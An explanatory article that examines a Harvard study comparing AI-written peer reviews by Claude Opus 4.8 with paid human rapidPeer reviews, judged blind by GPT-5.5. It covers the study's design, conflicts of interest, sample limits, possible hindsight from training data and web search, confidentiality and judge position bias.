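# How the Harvard rapidPeer study compared AI and human peer reviews

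## What the study asked and what it reported

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, Gary King and Steven Worthington (2026) of Harvard University's Institute for Quantitative Social Science (IQSS) compared an AI model's peer reviews with those that paid human experts wrote of the same research papers. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, an IQSS service that gets scholars expert comments on a draft before they submit it to a journal. King and Worthington concluded that the AI reviews were better "by every measure we could construct". How widely that conclusion applies depends first on what a peer review is for.

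### The two jobs of peer review

If an editor at a scholarly journal thinks a submitted paper is worth considering, they send it to a few independent researchers in the same field. These reviewers, who are usually unpaid, read the paper and write reports on it. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. If the authors revise it, the reviewers may read it again. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that a review helps the authors improve their work and helps the editor decide whether to publish it.

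A peer review usually has to both advise the authors and help an editor decide whether to publish, and these purposes call for different things. Advice to authors is good if it names real problems that they can address. An editor needs to know whether a flaw is fatal or repairable, and whether a sound paper is important enough for the journal. A reviewer could list twenty real, fixable defects without helping the editor make that decision. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, describes judging importance as deciding "what a field should read" and thinks an accountable person has to do it. An earlier paper that Turner co-wrote proposed using AI for quality control in reviewing while humans kept the judgments about novelty and feasibility. Turner now suspects that this division was a little too conservative for the part of reviewing that helps authors.

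King and Worthington tested only how well reviews help authors. IQSS asks rapidPeer reviewers to be comprehensive and useful to someone revising a draft. It tells them not to focus on whether the paper suits a given journal or meets a given standard, though they may offer suggestions about publication. Nobody in the study accepted or rejected a manuscript, so the study offers no evidence on whether AI reviews would help editors make better decisions.

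Even the evidence on how much the reviews help authors is indirect, because the judges compared the reviews as texts. King and Worthington state that they did not measure how much the papers improved when their authors revised them. A review that looks more useful to a careful reader probably is more useful most of the time, but authors sometimes ignore good suggestions and act on bad ones.

### Why they ran the comparison, and how it worked

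King and Worthington cite research on long-standing complaints about human reviewing: long delays, heavy demands on reviewers' time, low agreement between reviewers of the same manuscript, and major errors that reviewers miss. AI reviewing has drawn different complaints, including invented sources, confident false statements, excessive leniency and breaches of confidentiality. According to King and Worthington, earlier scholars had concluded at most that AI should supplement human reviewers. In the largest deployment so far, the organizers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, added one clearly labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

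Turner points to Paul Bloom, the editor of the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, who had suggested a similar experiment in which researchers and editors would compare human and AI reviews. Bloom had argued in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* that the interesting comparison is between an AI reviewer and the median human one. King and Worthington chose a harder comparison, which is why their title includes the words "at their best". The median reviewer is overworked and unpaid, so an AI that outperformed that person might still do worse than a well-paid expert with clear instructions.

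The study used two large language models, which are programs that have learned from vast collections of text to analyze and produce written language. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a review of each manuscript, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acted as the AI judge. The judge is given two reviews without their writers' names and asked which is better. A researcher can do this for every pair of reviews and repeat it at will, which is seldom practical with human experts. Because AI models can prefer AI-written text, King and Worthington picked a judge from a different company, so that it would not be judging a review by a model from its own family. Models from different companies might still share a preference for AI-written text, so they ran separate checks for that.

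RapidPeer reviews are double-blind, meaning that the reviewers do not know who wrote the paper and the authors do not know who reviewed it. Kosuke Imai, a political scientist who has used the service, says on Harvard IQSS's *rapidPeer* page that this anonymity makes reviewers comfortable criticizing the work. The study also used blinding when three former journal editors compared some of the reviews in pairs. They did not know that an AI model had written one review in each pair.

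### The authors and the paper's two versions

King directs IQSS and is a University Professor at Harvard. Worthington is the institute's director of data science. Their study is a working paper, meaning one shared before a journal has accepted it, and it has at least two versions.

King and Worthington dated the first version October 22, 2026, and King posted it on his website that day. They dated the second October 28. The abstract is identical in both, and so are the main findings in the introduction. Most of the changes are in how they present their evidence. In the second version, they added a separate section for the robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under other ways of doing the analysis. They also moved the survey of rapidPeer's users from the appendix into the body of the paper and announced a discussion of the "remaining threats" to what a reader might infer from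 the results.

Two critics wrote before the date on the revised version, which matters a little for reading their criticism. Turner wrote on October 24, and Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, on October 27. Most of the press coverage came later. Jones (2026), in *AI Article Review ‘Better Than Humans at Their Best’*, covered the study for Times Higher Education on November 4, and the American site Inside Higher Ed republished the story the next day. Dolan covered it for the psychology news site PsyPost on November 12.

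### The headline results

The study covers 134 pairs of reviews, each with one human and one AI review of the same manuscript. The AI judge preferred the AI review in all 132 pairs where it reached a consistent verdict, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, its choice changed with the order in which it saw the reviews. The three former editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 comparisons. The AI judge also gave the AI reviews higher average ratings in all seven areas it scored, from methods to figures and tables. King and Worthington found no invented sources in the AI reviews. When they had the reviews' statements checked against the manuscripts, 57 of 1,039 checks on the AI reviews (5.5%) found an incorrect claim, compared with 152 of 956 on the human reviews (15.9%).

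### What the authors expected, and what they stood to lose

"We thought [that] we would find good justification for human reviewing," King told Jones, and therefore for rapidPeer, which King called "a beloved organization". King said that was "not what we found" and that the service will now have to "pivot". King and Worthington describe this expectation more mildly in the paper, writing that research on earlier models had led them to expect the AI to win in some areas, some of the time.

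The two statements are reasonably consistent, since a person can expect a split result and still think the human half of it will justify a human service. According to the subheading of the news story, King set out "to prove the value of human reviews", but King's quoted words describe an expectation, not an aim. Both accounts are recollections from after the results were in. They are believable because most published opinion at the time was that AI could only assist human reviewers.

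King and Worthington also disclosed a conflict of interest, since they helped create rapidPeer and help run it. According to EconoTimes, which reports the disclosure, they remarked that the findings did not favor the service. The interest is one of reputation and institutional ambition rather than customer revenue, because scholars use rapidPeer free of charge and a gift from Alexander and Diviya Magaro supports it. In its *Roadmap* for the service, Harvard IQSS said it wanted to "set a new standard for the research journey across Harvard and the world". RapidPeer already served all Harvard departments, Washington University in St. Louis and the University of Notre Dame, and the institute planned to promote it more widely, partly through paid marketing. A finding that a commercially available AI model writes better reviews than the service's own experts is awkward for that plan.

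Anyone who runs a comparison like this makes dozens of small decisions, such as which model to use, how to word its instructions, what to count as an error, and which checks to report. Researchers who want a particular answer can bias those decisions without quite noticing. King and Worthington's known stake in rapidPeer, if it affected their decisions at all, would have led them to favor the human reviewers. Readers can therefore largely set aside the suspicion that King and Worthington arranged the result to benefit their service.

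It does not address honest mistakes of method. If GPT-5.5 favors the way AI models write, it does so whatever King hoped to find. Erz, a critic of the study, keeps the two matters apart. Erz credits the authors with seeking ethics review, keeping the manuscripts out of the AI companies' training data, running many robustness checks and faithfully discussing the study's limits. Erz nevertheless calls the methodology flawed, taking several objections from other scholars who had gone through the appendix. Among Erz's objections are that nearly all the papers were quantitative and that an AI model drew up the dimensions on which the AI judge compared the reviews. Erz notes that King and Worthington had experts double-check this work, but doubts that those experts knew the papers' fields well enough.

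Erz also thinks a success rate near 100% is suspicious in itself, since researchers are usually happy with an *r*² of about 0.3, meaning that their model accounts for about 30% of the variation in what they are studying. The comparison is loose because a win rate measures how often one review beats the other and ignores the margin, so a moderate advantage will bring it close to 100% if it is consistent enough. A lopsided score is a good reason to examine the judge closely, but it is weak evidence that something went wrong.

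King and Worthington also have mixed interests in the result. They claim that the AI reviews were better and that the human reviews were about as good as human reviews get. The first claim is bad news for rapidPeer, but the second is high praise that comes partly from the people who run it. King and Worthington base their description of the human reviews as "of exceptionally high quality" on their own judgment and that of rapidPeer's staff, a survey of authors, and informal conversations with former journal editors. If the human reviews were merely decent, the AI would still have outperformed them, but they would be a weaker comparison than the title suggests.

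In the interview with Jones, King called the opportunities for AI to make reviewing more efficient "enormous" and imagined a review process that takes a week and a half. The institute already has a reviewing service and its director expects to change what it does, so it may not lose much from the finding in the long run. Researchers also gain attention from any striking result. None of this is a reason to think that King and Worthington shaded their analysis. But "the result went against their own interest" is a fair description of rapidPeer as it stood in October 2026 and a less certain one of the institute's prospects. It doesn't apply to their praise of the human reviews. On the quality of those reviews, the opinions of people outside the service are worth more than those of its staff.

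## The papers and the human reviews

King and Worthington used the human reviews that rapidPeer had collected in its ordinary work since 2019, rather than commissioning new ones for the study. The comparison therefore depends on whose papers the service accepts, how it finds reviewers and what it asks them to do.

### How rapidPeer works

IQSS launched the service in early 2019 as the Peer Pre-Review Program and later renamed it. For its first four years it served only Harvard. Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) became the first outside partner in April 2023 (Salazar, 2023, *IQSS Welcomes WashU into Magaro Peer Pre-Review Consortium*), and Notre Dame followed.

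According to its *Submissions* page, rapidPeer is open to faculty of any rank, postdoctoral researchers, graduate students preparing a paper for academic job applications, and people who finished a doctorate within the past two years and have a paper based on it. They must be social scientists, which here includes researchers in public health, history, law and business. Their research must concern "human beings as whole organisms", so a study of a single organ or of metabolism does not qualify.

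An author requests an account through a form, and an administrator approves it, according to rapidPeer's *Help* page. The author then uploads a PDF without names on it, names the kind of journal the paper is meant for, and can point out sections that need extra attention. The author must also name eight to ten potential reviewers from other institutions, and may list people who should not review the paper. RapidPeer sends the anonymous manuscript to a reviewer and aims to return the review within 30 days. In 2023 WashU reported that reviews took just under four weeks on average.

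King and Worthington write that experts in the field choose the reviewers, though authors evidently have a part in this. In 2023, authors could suggest names or leave the choice to the program's associate editors. Harvard IQSS now lists two associate editors, a specialist in survey research and an economist, so for a paper in anthropology or law, much of the knowledge of who could review it well probably comes from the author's own list. That is a sensible way to find someone who knows the subject, but it also gives authors some influence over who reads their work.

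King and Worthington say the reviewers are paid "well". In its announcement, WashU offered the service to its faculty at cost, typically $500 per submission. If that covered one review and some administration, the reviewer received a few hundred dollars. RapidPeer also tells reviewers that if they do a good job, they will probably get another chance to earn a fee or to submit a paper of their own.

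In return, the reviewer has to read the entire paper, make constructive suggestions throughout and write at least 1.5 to 2 pages. King and Worthington contrast this with the journal reviewer who looks for a fatal flaw on page 3 so they can stop reading. In *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) counts 13 points in the guidelines.

An anonymous job advert on the hiring site Freelancer contains what looks like an early version of them. The advert's anonymity makes it a weak source, but its wording closely matches King and Worthington's description. It has questions on seven subjects: theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. One question is whether the author has admitted the paper's weaknesses, so that a journal reviewer cannot complain that "the author didn't even notice". Reviewers are also asked to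 leave out suggestions that belong in a follow-up study. The AI judge later compared the reviews in the same seven areas, so the early reviewers, at least, seem to have known what a complete review should cover. But they had only two pages, which is a little over a quarter of a page for each subject.

King and Worthington later gave the current guidelines to Claude as its instructions for one of its two sets of reviews.

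### The 124 papers

The study covers all 124 eligible papers that scholars submitted between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 114 had one human reviewer and ten had two, which makes 134 human reviews. Claude wrote one review per paper in each of its two sets, so for those ten papers the same AI review appears in two review pairs, and the 134 pairs are not fully independent. Some authors also submitted repeatedly. Kosuke Imai had used the program "five or six times" when he spoke to Gottesman and Bernhardt for *Streamlining the Publication Process with the Magaro Peer Pre-Review Program*. The result is so lopsided that neither kind of overlap could change it much.

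King and Worthington included every eligible paper, which was a good decision because it kept them from picking papers that suited one side. However, researchers had already done some selecting by submitting papers they thought were worth an expert's time. These papers came from three research universities and averaged about 16 a year. Journals also receive many weak manuscripts, which are probably less common in this sample.

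RapidPeer also accepts other documents, including grant proposals, book proposals and preregistration plans, in which researchers set out their methods before they collect data. The study's figures cover only papers, so they don't measure how useful reviews of these other documents are. Taylor Carlson, a political scientist at WashU, told the university that a review of a plan had improved the design of a costly study before it began.

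King and Worthington say the papers included statistical analyses of data, formal mathematical models and "purely qualitative studies", which rely on material such as interviews, observation or documents without statistical analysis. The examples that Harvard IQSS displays on the service's page give some idea of the subjects. One is about how the political climate affected anti-Black content in 1890s media, and another is about whether trustworthy and untrustworthy publishers belong to separate news ecosystems. A third, in psychology, is about how the brain's visual cortex represents nearby space. Its inclusion suggests that the service has not always applied its whole-organism rule strictly.

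### How much of the work was qualitative

Erz relays the objection that the papers were almost exclusively "quantitative/empirical". This does not contradict King and Worthington's mention of qualitative studies, which would be accurate even if there were only three or four. The disagreement is about whether the phrase "wide range of research" implies that qualitative work is well represented.

Most of rapidPeer's users probably work with numbers, because the service belongs to an institute for quantitative social science and began by serving that institute's own affiliates. Its *About the Journal* page does welcome research with "either a quantitative or qualitative focus". Harvard IQSS says in its roadmap that it serves disciplines "focused on empirical research", which doesn't exclude qualitative scholars, since a year of interviews is empirical work. Erz's "quantitative/empirical" combines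 two categories that are better kept separate.

If the sample included only a few qualitative papers, the study could not estimate the AI's win rate on them precisely, even if the AI review won every time. Suppose there were five, each with one human review, and the AI won all five comparisons. With a true win rate of only 55% on such papers, the AI would still do that about one time in twenty (0.55 to the fifth power is 0.05), so five straight wins could not rule out a rate that low by the usual statistical standard. For papers like most of the sample, the 132 wins in 132 decided pairs rule out a rate below about 98%.

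Qualitative papers may be harder for an AI reviewer. A reader of an ethnography, a study based on long observation of a community, may need to know the place or the people to tell whether the interpretation is plausible, and the manuscript contains only what its author chose to report. A reader can usually check more of a statistical paper from the text alone. But this is a guess about why the win rate might differ, and the human reviewers had no clear victories on the qualitative papers in the sample either, however many there were.

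### How far the sample reaches beyond social science

According to Salazar, IQSS defines social science as any research with a social or human focus. The rules of an IQSS grant program also refer to research on "human beings holistically". The sample can therefore include psychology, public health and law as well as economics and political science.

The set of papers includes little or nothing from physics, chemistry, engineering or most of biology. Reviewers in those fields often have to judge whether a laboratory procedure could have produced the reported result, and an AI's win on a paper about voting is little evidence of that skill. According to EconoTimes, King and Worthington said more evidence was needed to determine whether the results hold outside rapidPeer and the social sciences.

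### What "at their best" means

In this study, human reviews "at their best" are reviews that suitable experts wrote under good conditions. The reviewers were paid and anonymous, had clear instructions and about a month, and had a reason to want more work from the service. King and Worthington say they know of no collection of human reviews "written under better conditions".

RapidPeer looks for reviewers who know the subject, and they are often eminent. Notre Dame's Rooney Democracy Institute describes them as distinguished scholars from more than 60 institutions. But nobody showed that they were the best reviewers in their fields, or that these were the best reviews they could have written. Reviewers received a flat fee and had to write at least two pages, which gave them a reason to stop there. Xinzhiyuan reports that quite a few of the human reviews did not mention the figures and tables,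 although the early guidelines included questions about them.

The phrase also refers to one reviewer at a time. A journal editor usually collects two or three reports on a paper, partly because different readers notice different problems. King and Worthington compared each human review separately with the AI's, even for the ten papers that had two. Two good reviewers together might have come closer. But a scholar could also ask for several AI reviews, at far lower cost, and it is not obvious that pooling reviews would help the humans more than the AI.

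King and Worthington checked whether mediocre reviews were dragging down the human results. According to 新智元, they kept only the human reviews with ratings in the top 40%, then took the 28 pairs in which the human review came closest to the AI one. The human reviews won none of the 28, and the best of them still scored 0.7 points below the AI on a ten-point scale. This check addresses the worry that a few lazy reviewers account for the result, but the ratings probably came from the AI judge. If so, and if that judge rates quality poorly, it would have selected the wrong reviews.

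### The evidence that the reviews were good

The best evidence of the reviews' quality comes from the authors who received them. RapidPeer surveyed these authors a week after delivery, and 65 of the 74 who answered (88%) rated their review's quality as high or very high. Their median rating for willingness to recommend the service to other faculty was 10 out of 10. 字母榜's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026), another Chinese press report, adds that 60% gave the top rating for quality. This could mean either 60% of all 74 respondents (about 44 people) or 60% of the 65 who rated the quality high or very high (39 people).

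Many authors did not answer. If rapidPeer sent one questionnaire for each of the 124 papers, 50 went unanswered. The share of authors who rated their review highly would fall from 88% to 52% if all 50 were unhappy, and rise to 93% if all 50 were pleased. The first case is very unlikely, because people also skip surveys for reasons such as being busy. But an author who found a review useless may be less inclined to respond, so the true figure could well be somewhat below 88%.

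The authors who answered had reasons to be generous. They had received expert advice free or at a subsidized price, often from someone on a list they had drawn up, and the review could not get their paper rejected. Stephen Chaudoin, a Harvard political scientist, told Gottesman and Bernhardt that the program's reviewers could "let themselves be more positive and balanced", and that the same person reviewing for a top journal would probably reach a different verdict. Yuhua Wang, another Harvard user, called the reviews "friendly". Friendliness is good in a review and may make the author more likely to act on it, but it also raises satisfaction whether or not the reviewer has found the paper's worst problem.

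After one week, too, few authors would have finished revising, and fewer still would have heard from a journal. The individual stories that IQSS and WashU publish include more about journal outcomes than the survey does. William Nomikos, then a political scientist at WashU, received two reviews of a paper on violence against peacekeepers, used them as a "punch list" for revision, and was then invited to revise and resubmit the paper by *World Politics*, a leading journal. Wang was sure that one paper would have been rejected outright without the service. These accounts are credible, but the institutions chose them to promote the program, and neither scholar could know how a journal would have responded to the unrevised draft.

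The larger gap is the lack of a comparison group. To show that these reviews were unusually good, one would want the same authors to rate their most recent journal reviews on the same scale. The survey's 88% would be stronger evidence if 40% of them called those journal reviews high quality than if 70% did.

King and Worthington informally consulted some former editors of major journals, who have read hundreds of ordinary reviews and so had a standard of comparison that individual papers' authors lacked. All of them said that the rapidPeer reviews were among the best they had seen as editors. Their opinion would be stronger evidence if they had rated a mixture of rapidPeer and journal reviews without knowing which was which, because people asked informally about a colleague's project tend to be kind.

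The design of the service is the most convincing evidence that the human reviews were good. Reviewers who are paid, have agreed to read the whole paper and hope to be invited again will usually do better than volunteers reviewing in their spare time. It is reasonable to believe that the rapidPeer reviews were better than the average journal review, but the evidence that they were "of exceptionally high quality" is weaker.

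### Whether humans wrote all the human reviews

Some of the reviewers could have used AI themselves, as is common elsewhere. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of AI reviewing in finance and accounting, reports that an AI detector judged 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, to be entirely AI-generated and found traces of AI in over half. Detectors make mistakes, but reviewers also admit to using AI. The organizers of ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, randomly assigned some reviewers to a group that was not allowed to use AI, and 新智元 reports that 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers in that group said they had used it anyway.

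King and Worthington believe that people wrote all of the rapidPeer reviews, "near as we can tell", noting that many predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In an article that was online by April 2023, Gottesman and Bernhardt reported that the program had completed more than 60 reviews, though some may have been of grant proposals and other documents. So perhaps half of the 134 reviews are early enough to be beyond suspicion, but the rest need another argument to show that people wrote them.

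For those, King and Worthington's best argument is that neither the quality nor the style of the reviews changed over time. AI text has a recognizable style, so if many reviewers had started pasting it in during 2023, the later reviews should read differently from the earlier ones. But a reviewer who used AI only to find missing references or tidy a paragraph would be much harder to notice.

They also mention that the reviewers were paid and were responsible for what they wrote. A reviewer who wants another invitation has a reason to be careful, but a fee for two pages of comments could also tempt a reviewer to have AI write them.

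Even if some of the later reviewers used AI, that would not explain the result. The AI judge did not consistently prefer the human review in any of the 134 pairs, including those whose human review predates ChatGPT.

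## How the AI reviews were written

King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 write two reviews of each of the 124 papers, 248 in all. In the matched condition, they gave the model no tools and the same guidelines that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers. In the tuned condition, they gave it a prompt written for an AI reviewer and let it search the web.

### The model and its settings

They ran the model at its maximum reasoning setting. The model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and a higher setting lets it do more of this, which costs more but usually helps with difficult material. Someone who pastes a paper into a chat window with the default settings may therefore get a weaker review than those in the study. Stronger models have come out since. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Opus 4.8 led one intelligence ranking for about a week in mid-2026 before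 Claude Fable 5 overtook it. Turner has used the newer Opus 5.5 to review King and Worthington's paper.

Claude wrote each review in a fresh session, with nothing carried over from its work on other papers or from its other review of the same paper. It made one attempt per paper in each condition. If King and Worthington had generated ten reviews each time and kept the best, they would have overstated the quality of the review an ordinary user gets.

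AI reviews vary from one run to the next, which is the drawback of a single attempt. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which AI models scored papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score every time for only 56.5% of the papers. Ten matches in a row is a strict test, so a model can fail it often and still be fairly consistent. A model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would pass for only about 54% of papers (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54).

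Scores are also easier to compare than reviews, since two runs can produce the same score but different criticisms. In the Harvard study, luck may have affected the outcome for any one paper, but it could hardly have favored the AI across 124 separate attempts. The study doesn't show how much a second AI review would add to the first.

### The two conditions side by side

| | Human reviewers | AI, matched condition | AI, tuned condition |
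|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript | Anonymous copy | Anonymous copy, with figures and tables | Same as matched |
| Supplementary files | Available | Not provided | Not provided |
| Instructions | rapidPeer guidelines | The same guidelines, word for word | A prompt written for the AI |
| Web search | Presumably, if they wished | No | Yes, 12.4 searches per review on average |
| Reviews per paper | One, or two for ten of the papers | One | One |

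新智元 compares the tuned prompt to the instructions of a strict academic supervisor. Claude had to read the whole text and the figures closely and search for earlier research that the paper's author had missed. It could cite only works that it had found in a search and could link to. It also had to work out which problems the whole paper depended on, start with the two or three most important, and leave out pleasantries and padding.

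Most of these instructions address known faults of AI reviewing. The rule about links guards against invented sources, the ban on pleasantries may reduce leniency, and putting the main problems first should reduce nitpicking. 字母榜 relays King and Worthington's example of nitpicking, in which an AI reviewer may judge 2+2=4 correct and still complain that the author has not defined the plus sign.

King and Worthington wrote the tuned prompt before any judging and never adjusted it in response to the judges' scores. If they had revised it enough times after seeing GPT-5.5's ratings, they would have ended up with reviews that GPT-5.5 rated highly, whether or not those reviews were any more useful to authors.

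The researchers also left the judging criteria out of the prompt so that Claude could not tailor its reviews to them. The prompt and the criteria still overlap, since the prompt told Claude to study the figures and look for missing research, and "figures and tables" and "sources" are two of the seven review areas. This gave Claude little unfair advantage, because the early version of the human guidelines had questions on both subjects, and any sensible advice to a reviewer would mention them.

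### What each condition can show

The matched condition is the better test of the reviewers themselves because the human and the AI had the same manuscript and instructions, so differences between their reviews come mainly from who wrote them. According to 字母榜, the AI judge preferred the matched AI review in all 134 pairs, so the AI's overall win does not depend on a clever prompt or a search engine.

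The human and AI reviewers had the same guidelines but may not have put in the same effort. A busy professor paid a flat fee may treat a list of 13 points as suggestions, while an AI model at its maximum setting can work through every one. An author would want the comparison to include this difference, but it means the AI's advantage could come partly from thoroughness rather than from better judgment about research.

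The tuned condition is closer to what a journal could deploy, since a journal would have no reason to give an AI reviewer instructions meant for people or to keep it offline. It is arguably also the fairer comparison, because each side works from instructions written for it. The study's headline result, 132 wins in 132 decided pairs, comes from this condition.

The two-pair difference between 134 and 132 is too small to show that the prompt and the web search made the reviews worse, and a win rate can't show an improvement when one side already wins every time. The effect of the tuned setup is easier to see on sources, which covers how well a review points the author to relevant literature. The matched AI was weaker there, winning only 62% of the time, while the tuned AI won every time.

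新智元 credits web search with that 38-point jump, but King and Worthington changed the prompt at the same time, so the difference reflects both changes. To separate the two effects, they would have needed two more sets of reviews, one with the rapidPeer guidelines and web search and one with the tuned prompt and no search. Search probably accounts for most of the increase, because a model without it can draw only on its training data and can't check whether an article exists.

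The study's accuracy checks also used different kinds of AI review. EconoTimes notes that the check for incorrect claims about the manuscripts used the matched reviews. According to 新智元, the check for invented sources used the references in the tuned reviews. The comparison of error rates, including the 5.5% figure, therefore leaves out the tuned reviews, which a journal would be most likely to use, though there is no particular reason to expect them to describe the manuscripts less accurately.

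### Supplementary files and the freedom to look things up

King and Worthington name two remaining differences between the human reviewers and the matched AI. One is that the humans could consult supplementary files, which in social science often contain further statistical tests, survey questions or proofs that did not fit into the main paper.

This mostly helped the humans, since a reviewer with the extra files can check whether an author has already dealt with a problem. The AI might ask for a test that was already in a file it never received. An author would find that request useless, but a judge who saw only the two reviews could mistake it for a valid criticism. So the missing files probably made some of the AI's reviews worse without always lowering their ratings. This could have affected a few close comparisons, but it seems unlikely to explain a win in every comparison.

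The two sides probably also differed in their access to outside information. The human reviewers had about a month and presumably an internet connection, so they could look up a half-remembered article or check how other researchers had used a dataset. The matched AI could not, which makes its 62% on sources look better, since it was working from memory. "Matched" therefore describes the materials that King and Worthington provided more accurately than it describes everything the two sides could use.

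### Whether the model had already seen the papers

The other difference they name may be more serious because it favors the AI. Scholars submitted these papers between 2019 and 2026, and the human reviewers read them at the time, but Claude reviewed all of them in 2026. Its training data may include work that came out after a paper's submission, perhaps even the finished paper.

This could help the model in two ways. If its training data included the published version of a 2019 draft, it might recommend changes that the authors later made, some of them suggested by journal reviewers or by the rapidPeer reviewer it was being compared with. Even without the published paper, its training data would cover later developments in the field. If statisticians found a serious flaw in a common method in 2021, a model trained in 2026 could point it out in a 2019 draft, while a human reviewer in 2019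 might have had no way of knowing about it.

To test whether later knowledge was helping the AI, King and Worthington divided the papers by year of submission. The model is much more likely to have learned from the older papers and the work that followed them, because journals have had years to publish both. A paper submitted in 2026 had probably not appeared anywhere when Anthropic collected the training data, although some authors post early drafts online. If later knowledge was helping, the AI's reviews of old papers should have received higher ratings than its reviews of new ones.

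新智元 reports that, without web access, the AI averaged 8.2 out of 10 on papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on papers from 2025 and 2026. Neither group is large, because the 124 papers are spread over eight years, so the test could miss a small advantage on older papers. A large advantage would be hidden only if something else made the older papers harder to review by almost exactly the same amount.

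The score on the newest papers is more informative than the comparison. Human reviews averaged about 6.0 across all years, and King and Worthington saw no change in the reviews' quality over time. The AI therefore seems to have kept a lead of about two points on the newest papers, where hindsight could help it least.

One weakness of the test is that hindsight may not affect the ratings. A judge might give an 8 to any thorough, well-organized review, whether its best point came from analyzing the manuscript or from remembering the published article. In that case, equal scores would not prove that the model worked without later knowledge, but hindsight also could not explain why the AI scored higher than the humans. Reliance on hindsight would matter more to an author with a new paper, who needs a reviewer that can find problems nobody has written about yet. The reviews of the 2025 and 2026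 papers are the best evidence of whether the AI can do that.

### Web search and hindsight

Web search makes the same problem worse. With the tuned prompt, Claude could search for a published version even if it did not remember one. An anonymous manuscript still has its subject, data and hypotheses, and a few searches on those could easily turn up the finished article. Every tuned review involved searching, with an average of 12.4 searches per review and more than 1,500 in total. Claude could have found the published article without setting out to, because it was told to find related research, and the research most closely related to a 2019 draft is often the article it became.

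The comparison by year does not settle this, because the reported scores come from reviews written without web access. The matched condition is a better safeguard. The AI also won every pair without searching, so its overall lead does not depend on anything it found online.

The perfect record on sources is harder to defend as a measure of skill, because Claude could recommend articles published after the human reviews were written. A judge comparing a rapidPeer review from 2020 with Claude's might well count a 2023 reference in the AI's favor. A journal using the same system on a new submission would get less of this benefit, because the later literature would not exist yet. King and Worthington could estimate the effect of hindsight by reporting the tuned AI's results on sources for only the 2025 and 2026 papers. It would probably still do very well on those, since search helps with older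 literature too, but 100% may be somewhat higher than a journal should expect.

### Ethics review and confidentiality

The study gave unpublished manuscripts to models from two AI companies. Claude reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 decided which review areas applied to each paper. An author who shares a draft before publication risks someone else using its ideas first. An AI company that trained on the draft could add to that risk if its model later reproduced parts of the text for a stranger.

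Erz credits King and Worthington with seeking an ethics review, which came from an institutional review board, a committee that examines research involving people. They also discussed possible legal issues and took steps to keep the papers out of both companies' training data. Turner says they disclosed using an enterprise AI account but gave little detail about how they used it. Companies that sell such accounts commonly promise not to train on what customers submit, which is probably as much protection as researchers can get without running a model on their own computers.

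Anonymizing the manuscripts helps to protect the authors' identities but not their ideas. Web search adds a smaller risk of exposure, since a model looking for work related to an unpublished finding may describe that finding in its search terms. This could matter for a draft from 2026, though it hardly matters by now for one from 2019.

Many journal reviewers could not do what King and Worthington did without breaking their publisher's rules. In *Using AI in peer review with confidence*, Panda (2026) explains that Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, lets reviewers use AI to improve the language, clarity and structure of reports they have written themselves, but says they should not share submitted manuscripts with AI tools. This guidance is for individual reviewers, and a publisher cannot easily check which tools and accounts they use. A journal that ran its own AI reviewer could choose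 the provider and negotiate the terms, as a university can, and could tell authors about the arrangement before they submit. By contrast, the scholars who sent drafts to rapidPeer in 2019 could hardly have expected an AI model to review them seven years later.

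## How the AI judge compared the reviews

Peer reviews have no answer key, so King and Worthington measured quality by comparing reviews. For each manuscript, GPT-5.5 read the human review and the AI review, picked the better one overall and in up to seven areas, and rated both from 0 to 10.

### The steps of the comparison

GPT-5.5 started with only the manuscript and listed which of seven review areas applied to it. Dolan names the seven areas as theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. Framing is how a paper presents its question and contribution, and communication is how clearly it is written. Most of the areas apply to almost any paper, but the judge could leave one out. King and Worthington give the example of a paper without figures, whose reviewers should not lose marks for ignoring them.

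They then locked the list so that GPT-5.5 used the same areas for both reviews of a paper. A judge that chose the areas after reading the reviews could have dropped those where its preferred review was weak.

According to 新智元, King and Worthington also removed the reviews' formatting before the judge saw them. AI models often use headings, bold type and bulleted lists, which would have made many of Claude's reviews easy to identify and might have made them look better organized. The wording was unchanged, so GPT-5.5 may well have recognized AI prose anyway.

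The judge then evaluated the reviews in three ways, which King and Worthington call "instruments". For the overall ranking, it chose between the two reviews, seeing only the reviews and not the manuscript. It also chose between them in each area on the paper's list. Finally, it gave ratings from 0 to 10. King and Worthington describe these as "individual ratings", which suggests that GPT-5.5 scored each review by itself. Scoring the two side by side might have lowered the weaker review's rating by contrast with the stronger one, so the gap between them would partly reflect the pairing.

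### Why the judge saw every pair twice

The order of two texts can influence which one a language model chooses, so a review could win because of its position. King and Worthington therefore had GPT-5.5 compare each pair twice, once with each review in first place. They counted a win only when GPT-5.5 picked the same review both times. If its choice changed with the order, they treated the pair as undecided.

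Under this strict rule, a judge that always picked the first review it read would leave all 134 pairs undecided, because it would choose the human review in one order and the AI review in the other. A judge that picked at random each time would choose the AI review twice in 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5), the human review twice in another 25%, and one of each in the remaining half. Each side would then win about 33 of the 134 pairs, and about 67 would be undecided.

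The rule can make a moderate preference look like a strong one. Suppose a judge picks the AI review 80% of the time, regardless of order, and makes each choice independently. The AI wins 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8), the human wins 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and 32% are undecided. If the researchers leave out the undecided pairs, the AI's win rate is 64 out of 68, or 94%. So a win rate among decided pairs is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs it leaves out. The study's overall rankings leave out at most two pairs, which is too few to matter.

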